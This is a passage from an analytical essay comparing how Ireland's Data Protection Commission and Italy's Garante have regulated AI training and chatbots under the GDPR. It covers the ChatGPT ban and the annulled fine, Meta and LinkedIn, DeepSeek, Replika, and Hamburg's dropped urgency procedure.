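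This is the best example so far of what supervision can achieve. Within weeks, the DPC took a legal position, which it had avoided doing with Meta and LinkedIn. If the companies keep their word, people like Tom will have protection that no opt-out could give them, since only Anna could have opted out.

The position on special category data is less settled. The DPC told the companies not to train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, which only restates the law. Several companies have committed not to use it, but talks with others continue. So information about Tom's illness would be safe in his email to Anna, but not necessarily in a health app she has connected to her agent.

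The DPC also did not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* pointed out. This matters particularly to users of Meta's apps, who cannot tell from the statement whether Meta has made a commitment. Such a commitment might protect private messages that someone else in a chat shares with Meta's AI.

The table sets out where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

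| Case | What the DPC did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: training on public posts | Recommendations | Training went ahead; noyb lost its Irish complaint |
| LinkedIn: training on members' data | Recommendations | Training on less data, with an opt-out |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | Recommendations | Launched with clearer information |
| X: training Grok, 2024 | High Court application | Undertaking, no ruling |
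| X: training Grok, 2025 | Inquiry | No known decision |
| X: sexualised images | Inquiry | No known decision |
| Google: PaLM 2 | Inquiry | No known decision |
| X: data gathered by Grok Bot | Request to stop | X suspended the training |
| Unnamed companies: private messages | Talks and a public statement | Commitments not to train |
| Irish government: facial matching | Inquiry | Infringements, fine and order; under appeal |

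### Recommendations or rulings?

A weakness of supervision is that the talks are private, so outsiders depend on what the DPC chooses to reveal. Even its published conditions can be hard to check. The DPC first wanted Meta's report on its safeguards by October 2025, but in its own annual report, published in June 2026, it described Meta's report as due "once a training run with EU/EEA data has been completed". It did not explain the change there, so the public cannot tell whether Meta missed a deadline or the DPC moved it. The DPC has also required a report from LinkedIn within five months of the start of training, but did not promise to publish it.

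The GDPR also lets people go to court over a regulator's binding decision that concerns them, but the DPC's advice to LinkedIn is not a binding decision. A member who finds the safeguards too weak has to sue LinkedIn, or lodge a complaint and wait for the outcome, as noyb did for 21 months over Meta. The companies lack certainty too, because a regulator that has "not approved" their training could still object to it later.

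The loss of scrutiny by other regulators may matter even more. The DPC consults them during supervision, but their comments on recommendations cannot force a binding vote at the EDPB, whereas their objections over Meta's advertising did. This gives the DPC more control over the outcome. There is no evidence that it prefers supervision for this reason, but its critics have good reason to worry about the effect.

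The DPC argues in its annual report that talks bring "better outcomes for individuals and the public as a whole". In September 2026 it called early engagement "the most effective path" to responsible innovation. The timing of its cases partly supports this argument. LinkedIn changed its plans within eight months, while the Google inquiry has lasted more than two years. A company that accepts a recommendation also has no reason to appeal, whereas TikTok persuaded the High Court to suspend the DPC's orders over data transfers to China. The DPC can also claim that its 2026 report gives other companies some guidance, although general advice, unlike a ruling, is not binding.

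The DPC also has limited resources. Its budget rose by only about €1 million in 2025, to €29 million, and the DPC is taking on new duties under the EU's AI Act. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*, commissioner Dale Sunderland calls the DPC's role as lead authority its "top priority" and adds, "We need both staff and technical expertise." An office of this size could not run a formal inquiry into each of 180 products, and most of them probably do not need one.

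A shortage of staff is a reason to choose test cases carefully, and a few rulings on the largest training programmes would answer questions that the DPC must now negotiate company by company. Supervision is a form of regulation, and the December commitments suggest it can work well. It becomes enforcement only when the DPC uses powers a company cannot refuse, as it did in the High Court in 2024. Companies have more reason to take the DPC's advice if they believe it will use those powers again.

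The DPC can also combine the two approaches, as it did when it obtained an undertaking from X and later opened an inquiry. It now has another chance to do so with X, which had reportedly already used other people's data from Grok Bot for training when the DPC asked it to stop. A formal decision on that conduct could turn the DPC's concern about people like Tom into a ruling they could rely on. There may be nothing for the DPC to decide about companies that dropped their plans for private messages before starting, because they may have broken no rule.

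## Is Italy's regulator tougher on AI, and has that worked?

Italy has been tougher on AI than Ireland, but mainly towards companies with no establishment in the EU, and its emergency orders have achieved more than its fines. The DPC negotiated with Meta for more than a year before the company trained its AI on Europeans' posts, whereas Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT in 2023 and negotiated afterwards. OpenAI changed the product within a month. The Garante later fined the company €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case belonged with the DPC.

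### The ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there.

The bug prompted the order, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. It saw no legal basis for training on the collected data.

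On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban subject to nine conditions, which it later listed in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users, let both object, and correct or delete false information about them. It had to introduce age checks and run an information campaign in the Italian media. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead.

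The Garante was willing to accept an opt-out instead of consent if OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, which OpenAI did. Noyb later insisted that Meta get users' consent. By 28 April OpenAI had published a policy on training, added objection forms and begun asking new users for their date of birth, though it was still researching how to correct false information. The DPC later obtained similar changes from Meta. The Garante got them in four weeks, but Italians lost the service in the meantime.

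### What the Garante found

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided the case on 2 November. The fine came to 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023, according to the legal scholar Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*. The Garante made five main findings:

- OpenAI had not notified it of the data breach. The company had told the DPC and assumed the news would reach other regulators, but without an EU establishment it had to notify the regulator of every affected country.
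- OpenAI could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022.
- The privacy policy was in English only and hard to find, and did not properly explain the use of personal data for training.
- OpenAI had no system for verifying users' ages.
- The company had run a small press campaign without agreeing its content with the Garante, which had ordered a campaign across all the main media.

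The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers, using that power for the first time.

On training, the Garante decided only that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis in time. It did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, a question the DPC also left open when it let Meta go ahead. The Garante referred that question to the DPC, along with the issue of ChatGPT's false statements, which it considered a continuing violation.

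### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Rome's ordinary court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) considered only the first, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case. It annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, and its reasoning became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026).

The court's reasoning depends on when OpenAI gained an establishment in the EU. OpenAI created an Irish company in March 2023, four days after the data breach, but the DPC did not recognise it as OpenAI's establishment until 15 February 2024. The DPC became the lead authority under the one-stop-shop that day. The GDPR does not explicitly cover a case that another regulator has already begun, so the court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which is not binding law but which it treated as authoritative guidance. Under the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead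 authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but had not decided it by February, so it should have handed the whole case to the DPC.

The Garante argued that it could still rule on violations that were already over. OpenAI's failure to report the breach, for example, was complete once the 72-hour deadline had passed in March 2023. The EDPB opinion states that the problem concerns "mainly" continuing violations, which the Garante took to exclude finished ones. The court read "mainly" as describing which cases arise most often. It added that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the violations before they knew who had the power to rule on them, and could split one case between several regulators.

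The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of a violation should decide who handles it. The court replied that only the facts had changed, not the law. It also found that no exception applied, including the one for purely local cases and the urgency procedure. In support, the court cited other regulators, which had sent their OpenAI files to the Irish regulator after February 2024.

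The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the fine was too high. It made each side pay its own legal costs, partly because the questions were new.

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland cannot, no regulator can, and a company could launch a product from abroad and escape fines by opening a European office while investigations are still under way.

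That danger is real, but the enforcement gap is not certain. The EDPB opinion also states that the transferred proceedings will continue under the lead authority, which suggests that the new regulator can act on the earlier conduct. Only a higher court can settle the point. In June 2026 PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, but there is no known report that it did so.

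### Companies without a European office

When a company has no EU establishment, it has no lead authority, and each national regulator can use its full powers on its own territory without sending a draft decision to its counterparts or justifying an urgency procedure. The Garante's best-known AI cases all began against companies in this position.

In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It is unclear whether Luka has paid or appealed.

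On 30 January 2025 the Garante also barred the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot from processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in place in March 2026, and there is no known report of the Garante lifting it since. According to Christakis and Monga, DeepSeek had no EU establishment as of June 2026, and about a dozen European authorities were investigating it in parallel.

Most of the DPC's AI cases concern companies based in Ireland, so it must submit its formal decisions in them to other European regulators for review. Comparing Italy's bans with Ireland's talks is therefore unfair if it assumes the two regulators faced the same choice.

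In two cases, though, the one-stop-shop did not prevent the DPC from acting. The DPC was as free as the Garante to act on ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI had even reported the data breach to it, but it did not ban the service in Ireland. Italy blocked DeepSeek, while the DPC lists it among the companies under supervision. These cases suggest a real difference in temperament between the two regulators.

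### The same complaint in other hands

noyb's complaints of June 2024 about Meta's AI training allow a closer comparison, because regulators in 11 countries received much the same complaint. Meta did have an Irish establishment, so a regulator elsewhere could stop the training only through the urgency procedure.

Hamburg's regulator declined to use the procedure on 17 June, three days after Meta paused its plan, but told noyb that it would consider other steps. According to noyb, France's regulator declined four days later because of the pause and continued to investigate. Austria's refused in August, citing the pause and telling noyb that individuals have no right to demand such a procedure.

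The other regulators passed the matter to Dublin. Spain's sent its file on 3 July, according to noyb. noyb's *C081-07 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* records that by 2 September the Norwegian and Dutch authorities had told noyb that they had forwarded their complaints too.

The Garante handled its copy of the complaint against Meta in the same way. It received the complaint on 11 June and forwarded it to the DPC on 31 July, and noyb records no urgent measure in between. By contrast, the Garante had stopped ChatGPT within ten days of a data breach.

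This restraint was reasonable in the summer of 2024 because Meta had already stopped. That reason no longer applied once Meta announced a new start date in April 2025. Of these seven authorities, only Hamburg's is known to have begun an urgency procedure then.

### Hamburg's five days

On 22 May 2025, Hamburg's regulator confirmed that it had sent Meta a "hearing letter", which lets a company respond before a possible order. The procedure could have stopped Meta from training on users' historical data in Germany for up to three months, according to Brandstätter (2025, *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that Meta had until 26 May to reply, the day before training was due to begin.

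noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) presented the move as a challenge to the DPC as well as to Meta. But Hamburg's objection was narrower than noyb's. Thomas Fuchs, the city's data protection commissioner, thought that Meta could legally use data published after mid-2024, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. The dispute was about older posts.

On 23 May, the Cologne court refused to stop Meta's AI training, and four days later Hamburg's regulator dropped its procedure in agreement with Germany's other regulators. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2025) explains that the Hamburg regulator took account of the ruling and wanted a consistent European approach, as EU regulators were planning to evaluate the training together. In a statement quoted in Leaders League's *Germany backs down as Meta moves forward with AI training* (2025), the regulator called an isolated German procedure "not a suitable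 path".

The decision is understandable, since a German court had just sided with Meta and a ban would have been local and temporary. But a later evaluation cannot undo training that has already happened. On the day Meta began training, Hamburg's regulator, the HmbBfDI, warned users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models.

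Hamburg's decision to drop the procedure also gave up the quickest way to get a binding EDPB decision on Meta's training. Fuchs had not changed his mind about the law. In Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court*, he still said the training should stop and predicted that the Court of Justice would eventually decide the matter.

### Which approach achieved more?

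Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an essay written the day after the Rome judgment, argues that European regulators have taken little formal enforcement action on AI. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states investigated ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a taskforce. Only Italy reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, and that decision is now void. Meanwhile, regulators have kept publishing guidance on how companies may train AI.

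No later decision about ChatGPT's launch is known, so that part of the argument still holds. But the essay's subtitle, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", is too sweeping for generative AI as a whole. It overlooks the Garante's Replika fine, and in July 2026 the Garante also fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists poor information for users, a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors among the reasons. Neither fine is large enough to worry a major AI developer.

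The essay credits Italy's regulator with changes to ChatGPT and Ireland's with changes to Meta's training plans, both without a lasting fine. But it exaggerates when it says Meta's final conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal", since Meta still relied on an opt-out.

The Rome court annulled only the November 2024 decision, which fined OpenAI, and the changes OpenAI made in 2023 did not depend on that fine. So although defenders of the DPC can point out that its talks with Meta left no fine for a court to annul, this is a weaker advantage than it seems. The Italian order also compares well with the Irish talks on speed.

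Italy's other advantage is that it published a reasoned decision on OpenAI's alleged violations, which the DPC has not done for Meta or LinkedIn. Other companies could learn from it that they must choose a legal basis before training begins and inform people who have never used the product. But those findings have no legal force since the annulment, and the Garante had already removed the decision from its website after the court suspended the fine in 2025.

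The unanswered questions are now for the DPC to decide. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm writes that the DPC will "presumably" take up all the alleged violations. In November 2024 the Garante ordered that its material on legitimate interest and false statements be sent to the DPC, but two years later the DPC does not appear to have announced an inquiry into OpenAI. Even if the DPC cannot punish what OpenAI did before February 2024, it can rule on any training since then.
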